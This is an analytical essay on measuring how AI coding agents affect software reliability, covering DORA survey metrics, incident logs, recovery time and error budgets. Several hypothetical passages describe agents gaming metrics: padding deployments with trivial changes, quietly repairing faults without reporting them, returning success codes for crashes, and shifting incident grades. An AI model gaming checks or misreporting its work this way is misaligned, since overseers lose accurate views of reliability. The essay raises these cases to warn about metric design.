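# Measuring how autonomous agents affect software reliability in practice

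## Delivery metrics: what DORA measures and whether it is valid

An AI agent is a system that carries out a software task over many steps with little human direction. It may edit files, run tests and open a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits to a codebase. Agents now write, review, deploy and repair much of the world's software, and people disagree about whether systems fail more or less often as a result. Measuring that effect starts with choosing a measure of failure, and a widely used set of measures comes from DORA.

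DORA is a research programme within Google Cloud that runs a yearly survey of people who build and operate software. It began in 2013, when Gene Kim, Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble worked together on the State of DevOps survey. (DevOps means joining software development to the operation of the running system.) In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Kim recalls that firms of that time dared to deploy only once a year, because a deployment took hundreds of risky manual steps. The early research suggested that teams could deploy several times a day, and that reliability required smaller and far more frequent deployments. Google acquired the programme in 2018. In RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025), Rachel Stephens describes it as a key reference point for the industry. RedMonk is an analyst firm, and Google is one of its clients.

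For most of its history, DORA tracked four metrics. *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) defines change lead time as the time from a code commit to its arrival in production, the live system users reach. Deployment frequency is how often a team deploys. The change failure rate is the percentage of deployments that cause failures in production and need a hotfix or rollback, and failed deployment recovery time is how long the team takes to recover from such a deployment. If automated tests stop a faulty change before it reaches production, DORA does not count it as a failure and regards it as proof that the deployment process works.

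### Survey answers, factors and clusters

These numbers all come from survey answers rather than deployment logs. DORA asks respondents about the main application or service they work on, and they answer by choosing a band. The bands for lead time run from less than an hour to more than six months. Those for change failure rate run from 0–2% through 2–4%, 4–8% and so on to above 64%, with most bands twice as wide as the one before. In 2025, the most common answer was 8–16%, which 26% of respondents chose, and about 38% chose a higher band. Wide bands make the questions easy to answer, but they can hide large changes. For example, a respondent whose service goes from a 9% failure rate to 15% would give the same answer both times.

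The researchers then use factor analysis to find questions whose answers rise and fall together across respondents. They treat these questions as indicators of one underlying quantity, called a factor, that nobody observes directly. They check how well the grouping fits using standard statistics. For example, DORA looks for a comparative fit index above 0.90 and a correlation-like "loading" of each question on its factor, ideally above 0.50. Cluster analysis is a separate step that groups respondents with similar answers. Finally, the researchers use regression to relate a factor such as delivery instability to a practice such as AI use.

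DORA's labels "elite", "high", "medium" and "low" came from a cluster analysis of each year's survey answers. Companies have widely misread them as fixed standards, but DORA never set a fixed threshold for elite performance, and RedMonk notes that no elite group emerged in 2022. A company that tells its teams to "become elite" is therefore setting a target that depends on who answers the next survey.

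### Five metrics and seven profiles

The change failure rate correlated strongly with the other three metrics, but statistical tests did not support combining all four into a single factor. DORA's researchers had long suspected that it was a proxy for rework, the unplanned work of fixing what a deployment broke. In 2024 they tested this by asking how many deployments in the last six months were unplanned and made to fix a bug that users could see. The answers grouped well with the change failure rate, and DORA split delivery performance into throughput and stability. Throughput now consists of lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time, and stability consists of the change failure rate and the new rework rate. In 2025 DORA reversed the stability measure and renamed it instability.

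DORA used to count recovery time as a measure of stability, but now counts it as a measure of speed. Its finding that AI use is associated with more instability concerns how often deployments create urgent extra work. It does not cover how long outages last, or failures that no deployment caused, such as an expired certificate or a surge of traffic.

The clusters of 2024, which DORA still formed from the original four metrics, already showed the two halves coming apart:

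| Level | Lead time | Deployment frequency | Change failure rate | Recovery time | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Under a day | Several times a day | 5% | Under an hour | 19% |
| High | A day to a week | Daily to weekly | 20% | Under a day | 22% |
| Medium | A week to a month | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Under a day | 35% |
| Low | One to six months | Monthly to half-yearly | 40% | A week to a month | 25% |

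The medium group's changes failed half as often as the high group's. DX (2024), a company that sells developer-measurement tools, called this unusual and pointed out that DORA had to choose which group to rank higher. DORA chose the faster group and said so.

In 2025 DORA replaced its tiers with seven team profiles built from eight measures: throughput, instability, team performance, product performance, individual effectiveness, time spent on valuable work, friction and burnout. "Harmonious high-achievers" and "pragmatic performers" each make up 20% of respondents, followed by teams "constrained by process" (17%), "stable and methodical" teams (15%), those in a "legacy bottleneck" (11%), those with "foundational challenges" (10%) and "high impact, low cadence" teams (7%). The profiles may well be useful descriptions of working life, but they are close to useless as an outcome for a study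 of agents, because a team can change profile when its members feel less tired, even if its service fails as often as before. RedMonk makes a related complaint, that companies will struggle to measure friction or burnout consistently and to follow a profile over time. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) records that the programme also dropped the long form of its name that year and officially moved from four metrics to five.

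### The AI findings of 2024 and 2025

Nearly 3,000 people answered DORA's 2024 survey. DORA measured AI adoption by how much respondents relied on AI, using a general question and questions about six tasks, including writing code, explaining it and writing tests. A 25% increase in adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. DORA described the throughput effect as small but likely negative. The result surprised the researchers because AI adoption was also associated with better code quality (3.4%), better documentation (7.5%) and faster code review (3.1%), all of which had improved delivery in earlier years.

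DORA's 2025 survey ran from 13 June to 21 July and drew nearly 5,000 respondents, 90% of whom used AI at work. Respondents with higher AI adoption now reported higher throughput, reversing the earlier result, but they still reported more instability. DORA plotted these estimates without printing their values, on an axis that stops at 0.20 standard deviations, so the associations are modest. Instability is second and throughput seventh in its list of ten outcomes, which is apparently ordered by the size of the association. Each estimate also uses fewer people than the full sample, because DORA randomly assigned respondents to one of four versions of the questionnaire.

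DORA attributes the reversal in its throughput result to adaptation, since people have had another year to learn the tools, the tools have improved, and organisations have adjusted around them. That may be right, but DORA asked different people different questions in the two surveys. It measured adoption in 2024 as reliance on AI across tasks, and in 2025 as a factor with three indicators: reliance on AI, trust in its output, and "reflexive use", the habit of turning to AI when a problem comes up. DORA had to correct its description of the 2025 factor in its errata. The units also changed, from percentages to standard deviations, so the difference between the two throughput results can't be treated as a measure of progress. The instability result is more robust in this respect because it held under both measures.

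These findings are even weaker evidence about agents. In the 2025 survey, 61% of respondents never used AI in "agent mode", where it works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight, and only about 17% used it daily or more often. DORA mostly measured outcomes associated with chat assistants and code completion, which may or may not have caused them. An agent that opens and merges its own pull requests could do better or worse, and the survey gives little basis for predicting which.

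### What the regression estimate claims

DORA is careful about the meaning of its estimate, at least in the methods. Take two people who share the same traits, environment and processes. The one with higher AI adoption will, on average, report a certain amount more or less of the outcome. In symbols,

instability = a + b × adoption + c × (traits, environment, processes) + error,

where b is the difference in reported instability, in standard deviations, that goes with a difference of one standard deviation in adoption. The researchers draw a causal diagram to decide which variables belong in the bracket. They also give b a sceptical prior, a starting assumption that the true value is probably small, so that noise across many outcomes does not produce false alarms.

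None of this establishes that b is the effect of AI. In 2024 DORA wrote of effects, but in 2025 it announced in a note that it would write of comparisons instead, to avoid giving false assurance about the underlying causes. Yet in the executive summary of the same 2025 publication, DORA writes that AI adoption "now improves" throughput and "still increases" instability. Readers who stop at the summary will take this as a causal claim, which DORA declines to make thirty pages later.

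For b to be causal, the bracket would have to contain every common cause of AI use and instability, including deadline pressure. A team that must ship a rewrite by March may both lean on AI and skip tests, and unless the survey captured that pressure, the resulting failures would be attributed to AI. AI adoption would also have to come before the instability. Teams with an unstable service may turn to AI because they have too many repairs to handle, and a single survey is not enough to determine which came first. DORA acknowledges that its survey captures one moment, so the order of events is theoretical, and that the programme ran neither a longitudinal study nor an experiment.

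If AI changes how a team works, say by producing pull requests so large that reviewers skim them, that change is part of AI's effect. A regression that compares only teams with the "same processes" can therefore remove part of the effect it is meant to measure. This depends on which processes the regression controls for and whether AI had already changed them when the respondent answered.

In the 2025 methods chapter, the researchers apply the whole procedure to simulated data and find the expected positive relationship. This is a sensible check on the arithmetic, but it cannot show that their causal diagram is true of real teams, because they generated the data from that diagram.

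### Self-report and the single respondent

The oldest objection to DORA is that people may not know, or may not admit, how often their deployments fail. RedMonk doubts that employees will tell an employer honestly that their own effectiveness is lagging, and questions whether developers are in a position to judge the performance of a team or product. Much of this applies more to companies that copy the questionnaire for internal use than to DORA's own survey, and RedMonk considers throughput and stability fairly measurable. But the doubt still applies to DORA's survey, because few developers keep a running count of failed deployments in their heads.

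DORA replies that it includes a question only if most respondents can answer it with reasonable accuracy, and that it tests the wording in interviews beforehand. It also argues that precision "isn't always required", because teams generally know whether their metrics are getting better or worse. Finally, it uses factor analysis to check that related answers are consistent with one another. This last check is weaker than it looks, because a gloomy respondent who marked down everything about the service would also give consistent answers.

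Reporting errors bias the estimated effect of AI use on instability only if they are correlated with AI use. Suppose reported instability equals true instability plus an error u. The regression then recovers b + Cov(u, A) / Var(A), where b is the coefficient it would recover without the error and A is adoption after adjustment for the other variables. If the errors are unrelated to AI use, the second term is zero and the estimate only becomes less precise. If heavy AI users overlook more failures than other respondents, or notice more, the estimate is biased, and surveying fifty thousand people instead of five thousand would not reduce the bias.

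The link between AI use and instability may be unreliable, because developers can misjudge how AI affects their work. DORA cites an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI tools slowed developers by 19% while the developers believed they had become 20% more efficient. But DORA asks about AI use and failures separately, rather than asking people whether AI caused their failures. Since 59% of respondents thought AI had improved their code and only 10% thought it had made it worse, enthusiasm for AI would more likely have led them to underreport instability than to exaggerate it.

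The 2025 adoption measure includes trust in AI output, which changes with experience. Someone whose service went down last month because of AI-written code will probably report more instability and less trust, and so have a lower adoption score. This would weaken the measured association between adoption and instability, so the true association could be stronger than the one DORA found.

A direct test would compare the survey answers with deployment logs and incident records from a sample of services, covering the same six months that the respondents had in mind. The average error would matter less than whether the error differs between heavy and light users of AI. A company that plans to rely on survey answers can first run this check on a few dozen of its own services.

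Another difficulty is that one person answers for a whole service. DORA links an individual's use of AI to their team's delivery performance, which it admits is an inferential leap. It argues that people are more likely to do something when their organisation does it too, so across thousands of answers individuals will represent their teams. DORA illustrates this with a simulation of two countries whose people average 6 feet 2 inches and 5 feet 6 inches tall, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a foot. In 1,000 random pairs, the person from the taller country was taller 97.2% of the time.

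The gap in that example is very large, about 2.7 standard deviations. With a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the same calculation gives the right order in only 56% of pairs, barely better than chance. A large sample can still detect a difference that small if the respondents resemble a random sample. DORA recruits through blog posts, email, social media, word of mouth and paid panels, and it warns that non-random samples and small differences could cause the method to give wrong results. Because 90% of respondents use AI, much of the variation in adoption may also be between colleagues on the same team, which would do little to explain why one service fails more than another.

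### Batch size and the definition of failure

People who answer the same question may also be counting different things. DORA defines the change failure rate as a ratio of deployments, but asks respondents what percentage of "changes to production or releases to users" degrade the service and need remediation. The two percentages can differ because one deployment can carry many changes. Similarly, DORA says it measures deployment frequency for each application or service, but asks how often "your organization" deploys. Teams will also disagree about what counts as a degraded service. Some will count a release that they rolled back after it reached 1% of users, and others will not.

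How far the choice between changes and deployments matters is a piece of arithmetic. Let each change be faulty with probability p, independently of the others, and let a deployment fail if it contains at least one faulty change. A deployment of n changes then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 2%, a deployment of one change fails 2% of the time and a deployment of ten fails 18% of the time. For a team that ships 1,000 changes, the expected figures are:

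| Changes per deployment | Deployments | Change failure rate | Failed deployments | Faulty changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 20.0 | 20 |
| 2 | 500 | 4.0% | 19.8 | 20 |
| 5 | 200 | 9.6% | 19.2 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 18.3% | 18.3 | 20 |
| 20 | 50 | 33.2% | 16.6 | 20 |

The code is equally good in every row, but the metric varies widely. Users experience nearly the same number of failures, with slightly fewer for large deployments because two faulty changes sometimes land together. A respondent on a team that deploys ten changes at a time could honestly answer "2%" or "18%", depending on whether they were thinking of changes or deployments, and those answers are three or four bands apart.

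An agent that changes the size of deployments will therefore change the change failure rate, regardless of its effect on quality. Suppose a team deploys changes one at a time and 2% of them are faulty. If an agent halves the fault rate but leads the team to deploy ten changes at a time, the change failure rate rises from 2% to 9.6%. If the team instead starts with ten changes per deployment at the same 2% fault rate, and an agent doubles the fault rate but deploys each change separately, the change failure rate falls from 18% to 4%. A manager relying on this metric would credit the agent with an improvement even though it doubled the number of faults.

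The rework rate has the same problem because its denominator is also deployments. If every failed deployment leads to one successful repair deployment, repairs make up 2% of all deployments when changes ship one at a time (20 of 1,020) and 15% when they ship in batches of ten (18.3 of 118.3). Larger batches therefore raise both metrics in DORA's instability factor, which is probably one reason they group so well.

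Batch size is also DORA's leading explanation for its 2024 findings. AI lets people write more code in the same time, so each set of changes probably grows, and DORA's research has consistently shown that larger changes are slower and more prone to instability. Larger changes may actually be worse because reviewers miss more in them and their parts interact in unexpected ways, in which case the independence assumption above fails and users are worse off. Or they may only look worse because the metric counts deployments. The survey answers can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

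Google Cloud (2025) explains the later result by saying that, without strong controls, a greater volume of changes leads to instability. This explanation has the same arithmetic problem, because volume alone cannot raise a ratio. If a team goes from 1,000 single-change deployments to 3,000 at the same 2% fault rate, its change failure rate stays the same, but it has three times as many failures, and its users could be much worse off. If the ratio rose, then faults per change, changes per deployment, or the way people count must also have changed.

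To correct for batch size, teams can record the number of changes in each deployment and trace each failure to the change that caused it. They can then report both faulty changes per thousand changes, which tracks quality, and failures per service per month, which tracks what users experience. If the records contain only the change failure rate F and a typical batch size n, the fault rate per change is roughly 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n), assuming faults are independent.

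### Targets, and whether speed and stability rise together

The same arithmetic makes the metric easy to game. A team with 18 failures in 100 deployments can add 100 trivial deployments that never fail, such as corrections to comments, and halve its reported rate to 9%. This was tedious for people, but an agent can do it continuously. An agent that opens many small, safe pull requests also lowers the rate, even if nobody intends to cheat. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) discusses DORA's May 2026 publication on AI's return on investment. In it, Viktor Farcic, one of the podcast's hosts, claims that every technical metric a company has is gamed. That claim is too broad to be much use, but it is a fair warning about any metric used to set bonuses.

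DORA tries to prevent gaming by discouraging targets. It tells teams to care more about improving than about reaching a particular level, and recommends comparing an application only with its own past. This avoids the problem of teams defining metrics differently, as long as each team keeps its own definitions fixed. It does less to prevent gaming, because teams can game a reward for improvement in the same ways as a reward for reaching a level. It also can't separate the effect of introducing an agent from the effect of a change in batch size when both happen in the same month.

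The last dispute is about DORA's best-known claim, that fast teams are also stable. In 2024 DORA found that throughput and stability correlated within all four clusters, but more than half of teams performed at different levels on the two. It said there might be no universal answer to whether it is better to deploy more often or fail less often. A year later it called the trade-off between speed and stability "a myth", because two profiles with 40% of respondents do well on both.

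Those profiles show that a team can be both fast and stable, but not that a given team can speed up without becoming less stable, which is what someone about to introduce agents needs to know. Teams that manage both may simply have better tests, simpler systems or more experienced staff. Other profiles also fit the claim badly. "Stable and methodical" teams are reliable but slow. DORA uses the "high impact, low cadence" teams to warn against speed without stability, although two pages earlier it describes their throughput as low.

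The AI results also fit the claim poorly, since in 2025 higher AI adoption went with both more throughput and more instability. Instability still went with worse product performance and more burnout, and DORA found no evidence that AI adoption weakens the link between instability and its usual harms. This check tested a version of the argument that instability hardly matters if a fast team repairs everything within minutes. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that it was no surprise to see throughput improve before instability comes down, because the pressure is always to move faster. On that view, the instability is temporary. Testing this would require following the same teams for several years, and DORA has no such panel.

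## Counting incidents and timing recovery

Most organisations that run software keep a log of incidents, the unplanned failures of a running service that they record and respond to. Each entry depends on someone noticing a failure, deciding to record it, grading its severity and naming a cause, so the log isn't necessarily a better source than a survey, even though it gives a date, severity and duration for each incident. Agents now do some of this work and change how people do the rest, so the log can change even if the service fails as often as before.

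Suppose a service has λ failures a month, people or monitoring tools notice a share d of them, and the team declares an incident for a share c of those. The log gains λ × d × c entries a month, so comparing logs shows only how this product changed and can't separate a change in λ from a change in d or c. If an agent cuts failures by 20% but better monitoring raises d from 60% to 80%, recorded incidents rise by 7%, assuming c stays the same.

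### From failure to record

Companies want to find failures before their customers do. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target of detecting internally more than 80% of the incidents in its two most serious grades. A team that uses an agent to reach such a target will log failures it used to miss, which raises its incident count. Agents can also lower the count. NeuBird, which sells an operations agent, claims in *Reduce MTTR* that the agent catches degradation so early that most incidents never generate a page, the alert that summons an engineer. If that is even partly true, a log that starts from pages will record fewer incidents, but users benefit only if the agent also prevented or shortened the failures.

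Agents can just as easily change how many incidents are declared. An agent can open a ticket for every anomaly or repair faults without reporting them. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) discusses a proposal to make agents the first responders and have them page a person only when they are stuck. To see the effect on the records, suppose a service has 80 ten-minute failures and 20 two-hour failures in a year, all of which the team records, and 100 five-minute blips, which it ignores.

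| Arrangement | Recorded incidents | Average recovery time | Minutes of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 32 min | 3,700 |
| Agent opens a ticket for every blip | 200 | 18.5 min | 3,700 |
| Team declares only failures over 15 minutes | 20 | 120 min | 3,700 |
| Agent quietly repairs 60 short failures in 2 minutes each | 40 | 65 min | 3,220 |

Only the quiet repairs help users, yet they double the average recovery time, while the automatic tickets nearly halve it.

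Grading matters because companies attach targets to grades. GitLab aims to mitigate more than 80% of incidents in its top two grades within 30 minutes. A team that does this for seven of ten such incidents scores 70%. If it regrades two of the slow ones below the top two grades, it scores 88% and meets the target. Even if nobody means to cheat, an agent that proposes grades can cause a similar shift by reading the written criteria more strictly or more loosely than the engineers did.

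The stated cause is probably the least reliable part of the record. Bunschoten (2025), in *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports*, collected 979 public incident reports from Google and found that only 258 stated a root cause, 56 of them too vaguely to classify. Even a clearly stated cause depends on where the investigators stopped. For example, they could
 blame an engineer for typing a wrong setting, the tool for accepting it, or the lack of funding for a check that would have caught it. Nash (2022) makes this point in a slide in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, which states that we construct causes rather than find them.

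When an incident involves an agent, people also have a motive to name one cause rather than another. Four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's retail site in one week of March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that its cause was unrelated to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. In the same statement, Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A researcher could defensibly code that incident as "AI tool involved", "no AI-written code" or "user error". While a company may want to play down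 an AI tool's role, engineers who resent being told to use the tool have a reason to blame it.

Amazon made a similar argument about an interruption in December 2025. The Decoder reports that the company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, because any developer tool could have led to the same mistake. That may be true, but measuring the effect of agents requires knowing how often the mistake happens with and without them, which a single incident cannot show.

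A study can avoid judging the cause of each failure by counting every failure in services that use agents and in comparable services that don't, then estimating the agents' effect from the difference. This adds noise, because some failures have nothing to do with anyone's changes. The noise seems tolerable, though, because earlier Google research, cited by Bunschoten, traced roughly 70% of the company's incidents to changes in a live system.

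### The case against average recovery time

Average recovery time is often called MTTR, short for mean time to repair, recovery or resolution, and GitLab stops its clock earlier, at mitigation. Teams also start the clock at different points, and starting it at detection can make earlier detection look like slower recovery. Suppose a fault begins to affect users at 9:00, an engineer notices at 9:20 and the team restores service at 10:00. A team that times from detection records 40 minutes. If an agent notices at 9:02 instead and service still returns at 10:00, the team records 58 minutes.

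Courtney Nash leads the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which by late 2022 held almost 10,000 public incident reports from 613 organisations. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) calls incident durations "grey data" because it is often unclear who decided when an incident began and ended, or whether software did. A 116-hour entry made one quarter's figures for the video company Wistia look terrible, but the company had been updating some logs and was not very worried.

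Even perfect timestamps would leave a statistical problem. In the VOID data, company after company shows the same lopsided distribution, with most incidents short and a long tail of very long ones. An average of such data depends heavily on which of the rare long incidents happen to fall in the period. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, showed how much this matters with a simulation. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.) Davidovič, a Google engineer, used real incident durations from three unnamed companies and proceeded as follows:

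1. Split a company's incidents at random into two equal groups.
2. Shorten every incident in one group by 10%, as if the company had bought a product that always works.
3. Subtract the average duration in the shortened group from the average in the other.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the improvement shows.

Nash's slides give the number of incidents behind the simulation, and Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results:

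| Company | Incidents in the data | Of which in 2019 | Runs in which MTTR looked worse | Runs showing a gain of 15 minutes or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 798 | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 350 | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 2,186 | 609 | 20% | 64% |

A product that did nothing would look harmful in about half of the runs. At Company A, a product that worked every time still looked harmful in 38% of runs, so the direction of the change is very weak evidence of whether a product helps.

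A formula explains why. If the durations have mean m and standard deviation s, and an improvement shortens incidents by a fraction r, then with n incidents split into two halves the chance of seeing the wrong sign is roughly

Φ(−r × m × √n / 2s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r at 10%, 173 incidents and a standard deviation twice the mean, this gives 37%, close to the result for Company A. Four times as many incidents would only bring it down to 26%. Many teams have fewer than 50 incidents a year, which is why anyone planning a rollout has to work out the sample size first.

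Nash's team repeated the experiment on about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. They too made half of the incidents shorter, and the average still appeared to get longer about a third of the time. Nash concludes that a team cannot use MTTR to judge whether it is getting better at responding. That is right for an improvement of 10%, but an agent that cut every recovery time by two thirds would be much easier to detect, and the simulation does not rule out using MTTR for that.

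A single long incident can change the result of a comparison between average repair times. Bunschoten compared Google incidents whose cause had lain dormant for some time with incidents that followed soon after their cause. The dormant group averaged 24.5 hours to repair and the other group 27.8, but one of the roughly eighty dormant incidents took 1,063 hours. After Bunschoten removed the longest incident from each group, the averages were 11.7 and 25.1 hours, a roughly twofold difference.

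In *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025), on the blog Surfing Complexity, Lorin Hochstein plotted the durations of 591 Cloudflare incidents from 2025 on a control chart, a manufacturing tool that flags values too extreme to be routine variation. Several incidents lay far above the upper limit. Hochstein concludes that the process is fundamentally unpredictable and that MTTR "will forever be useless". This doesn't quite follow from the chart alone, because a stable process with a long tail of durations would also put points above the limit. The better argument is that the difference between a 20-minute incident and a four-hour one can depend on whether the person who knows the relevant detail is around that day.

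Average recovery time (MTTR) also understates what users go through, and better data would not fix this, because a long outage counts once in the average but affects many more users than a short one. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, gives an example in which half of all outages end within 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts ten hours or more. If the durations follow a log-normal distribution, the MTTR is just over an hour, while customers, by Brooker's figure, experience around six. Six hours is the full length of the outage that an average affected request runs into. The request's remaining wait averages E[X²] / 2E[X], where X is the length of an outage, or about three hours. By either measure, an agent that speeds up only the easy repairs will improve the MTTR but do little for users affected by the worst outages.

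Duration is a poor stand-in for severity, so recording how long incidents last does not remove the need to record how severe they are. Across about 7,000 status-page incidents in the VOID data, Nash's team found no correlation between the two, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. In the announcement that Silicon UK carried, Nash says that some people had expected severe incidents to last longer, while others had expected companies to assign everyone to them and resolve them sooner. Both may happen and cancel out. The companies also assign the severity labels themselves, and inconsistent labels would weaken any correlation. Even without a correlation, an extra hour of the same outage can still matter to users.

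### What recovery time is still good for

The basic defence of reporting mean time to recovery (MTTR) is the formula availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR), where MTBF is the mean time between failures. QNX's *Decreasing the MTTR* points out that a system with instant recovery would be fully available however often it failed. This is a good reason to work on recovery but a weaker reason to report the average, because the formula also needs the frequency of failure, and the two together give total downtime, which a team could have measured directly.

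MTTR has a more practical use for managers. If repairs that took 20 minutes last year now take two hours, something is wrong with alerts, access or staffing, and a manager can investigate without first running a significance test. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes how Microsoft Azure used incident metrics to decide where to invest as it grew. To avoid misleading figures, Rootly's *Incident response metrics*, a guide from a vendor of incident tools, sensibly recommends defining the start and stop times, reporting each severity separately, counting a reopened incident once, and publishing the median and the 90th percentile beside the mean. Octopus Deploy defends MTTR for grouping organisations in research but warns that an average hides what a single team needs to learn.

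GitLab's share of serious incidents mitigated within 30 minutes is steadier than average recovery time because a 40-day incident counts the same as a 40-minute one. For the same reason, the measure doesn't capture how long the longest incidents last, and Brooker argues that these cause most of the harm. It is fine as a warning sign, but a study of agents that used it as the main outcome would miss the failures that matter most.

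### Measuring what users lose

The obvious replacement is to count failed requests. Google's *Implementing SLOs* defines a service-level indicator as the number of good events divided by all events, such as the share of web requests that succeed. A service-level objective, or SLO, is a target for that indicator, and the error budget is 100% minus the target. Over 28 days, or 40,320 minutes, an objective of 99.9% allows the equivalent of 40.3 minutes in which every request fails. Suppose traffic is steady, every request fails for 15 minutes in one outage, and a fifth of requests fail for an hour in another. The outages use 15 and 12 minutes of the budget, leaving 13.3 minutes, while the incident log would show 75 minutes of outages.

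Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company prefers to measure availability by requests rather than clock time because a global service is nearly always up somewhere. Counting requests also correctly gives less weight to outages in quiet hours. If that complete outage came at 4 a.m., with traffic at a quarter of its average, it would use under four minutes of budget. But a failed sign-up counts the same as a failed background check for new email, although the user minds the failed sign-up far more.

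Failed requests count even if nobody declares an incident, which is this measure's main advantage in a study of agents. It is still open to manipulation. In Google's worked example, a response with a server-error code counts as a failure and every other response as a success. An agent that catches a crash and returns an empty page with a success code would improve the indicator without helping the user. The formula in O'Reilly's *Constructing SLIs to Inform SLOs* divides good events by "valid" events only, so a team can also improve its score by declaring awkward requests invalid. The results also depend on where requests are measured. Server logs miss requests that never arrive, and artificial test requests can miss faults that affect only some users. Code in the user's browser comes closest to measuring the real experience, but the agents under study may be editing that code.

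Failed-request minutes are also noisy, because a few large incidents can dominate a total just as they can an average. If a service averages 20 independent incidents a year, and the standard deviation of their impact is twice the mean, chance alone makes the yearly total vary by about 50% and the number of incidents by about 22%. The total is closer than the count to what users lose, but it is harder to measure precisely.

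Failed minutes are a better outcome measure than whether a service met its objective, because a yes or no discards most of the information and teams revise their objectives. Error budgets can also hide harm. Google treats an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum, and a team that follows this advice releases faster when it has budget left over and slower when the budget runs low. If agents make changes riskier, such a team may release less often and end the quarter with the same number of failures. A study that looked only at the budget would then find no harm, even though delivery had slowed.

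Severity-weighted counts are meant to reflect harm while keeping the steadiness of a count. Suppose a company gives critical incidents 10 points, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. A year with 2 critical, 6 major and 30 minor incidents scores 68. Chance alone would move that score by about 25%, against 16% for the plain count of 38, because the rare critical incidents carry so much weight. Regrading one critical incident as major lowers the score by 10%. Plain counts have problems too, since a team that fears a high count will stop declaring incidents. De Vesine and Luck, two engineers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, warn in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter* that raw incident counts produce spurious insights and perverse incentives just as MTTR does.

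Customer reports reveal some failures that monitoring records as successes, such as a wrong total on an invoice, but they miss many others. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the December 2025 interruption to a tool for viewing cloud costs, which lasted 13 hours according to the Financial Times. A study based on complaints would have missed it. Complaints also rise with the number of customers and with press coverage, and one outage can produce thousands, so researchers should count distinct failures instead of tickets. A company can also reduce the number of tickets by hiding the contact form or by letting a chatbot take complaints that once became tickets.

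Outsiders can usually see only the failures a company chooses to post on its public status page. These records need cleaning before they can be used. Hochstein dropped maintenance notices, entries without a usable duration and all billing issues from Cloudflare's data. The longest billing issue had stayed open for 223 days, and one entry of that length would have raised the average duration of 591 incidents by about nine hours. The longest remaining incident lasted 18 days and was graded minor, while the longest critical one lasted 7 hours and 40 minutes. Hochstein also warns that outsiders can't tell how the time an incident was marked resolved relates to the time customers recovered. Bunschoten adds that Google may not publish embarrassing incidents and that its divisions may report at different rates. A company can also post incidents late, understate their severity or leave them out,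 and outsiders can't distinguish a change in these habits from a change in reliability. Status pages are useful for finding large outages, but they are a weak basis for comparing companies that use agents with companies that don't.

### Choosing the outcome before the study starts

For a service with steady traffic, the best primary outcome is usually failed-request minutes per service per month, from all causes, measured at a point that neither the agents nor the teams can alter. The researchers should first test this measure on a year or two of the services' past data, as Davidovič tested MTTR. They reduce the failures in a random half of the services by the smallest amount that would matter to the organisation, then count how often the measure makes that half look worse. If this happens almost half the time, they should switch to the number of separate periods in which, say, more than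 1% of requests failed for at least five minutes. A long outage then counts only once, so the measure reflects harm less well, but no single outage can decide the result.

Where request data don't exist, as with software that customers install themselves, evaluators can fall back on counting incidents that meet a written test of user impact. The reviewers who apply this test should not know which teams used agents.

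Each check should guard against a particular way of being fooled:

- **Declared incidents**, set beside the failures in the monitoring data. If declarations rise and measured failures do not, the recording has changed.
- **Distinct failures that customers reported and monitoring missed.** A rise here suggests that errors are passing as successes.
- **Deployments per service**, in case teams are protecting their error budgets by releasing less.

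Before any team gets an agent, the researchers should write down the primary outcome, the thresholds, the clock times used to measure recovery, the excluded requests and the treatment of extreme outages, all in one document. Otherwise someone could choose among half a dozen defensible measures after seeing which one favours the agents. Teams will want better monitoring during the study, and they can have it as long as the old detection rules keep running in both groups and the primary outcome is based only on those rules.

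## Surveys, vendor data and outage reports

Most of the figures circulating on AI and incidents come from companies that sell tools for monitoring, debugging or building software. These companies have data that outsiders lack, but they also sell more when customers worry about AI-written code. Their numbers also change as other people repeat them, so it is worth checking the original source.

### Two surveys of engineering leaders

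New Relic, which sells monitoring software, states on the web page for *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) that 78% of respondents reported more incidents. The heading above that line misstates this as "78% more incidents", and is the source of the claim that AI-written code brings such an increase. If every company had 50 incidents before and 78% of them had 51 after, the total would have risen by less than 2%.

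*AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production* (Tarre, 2026) describes the respondents as 200 US technology decision-makers, all managers or above with authority to buy software. All of them worked at companies that use AI to write software, so the survey has no comparison group. New Relic's summary doesn't give the wording of the question, so "more" could mean more than last year, more than before AI, or more than human-written code causes. A company that doubled its customers in the meantime could answer yes under either of the first two meanings even if AI had no effect.

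Tarre also reports that 82% had at least one production failure linked to AI-generated code in the past six months, and that 19% had faced no challenges with such code. If the groups don't overlap, they must be 163 and 37 people, or 81.5% and 18.5%, both rounded up. Everyone who had any challenge would then have had a production failure, which is hard to believe. More likely, the survey offered a list of problems and New Relic counted anyone who ticked one as having had a production failure.

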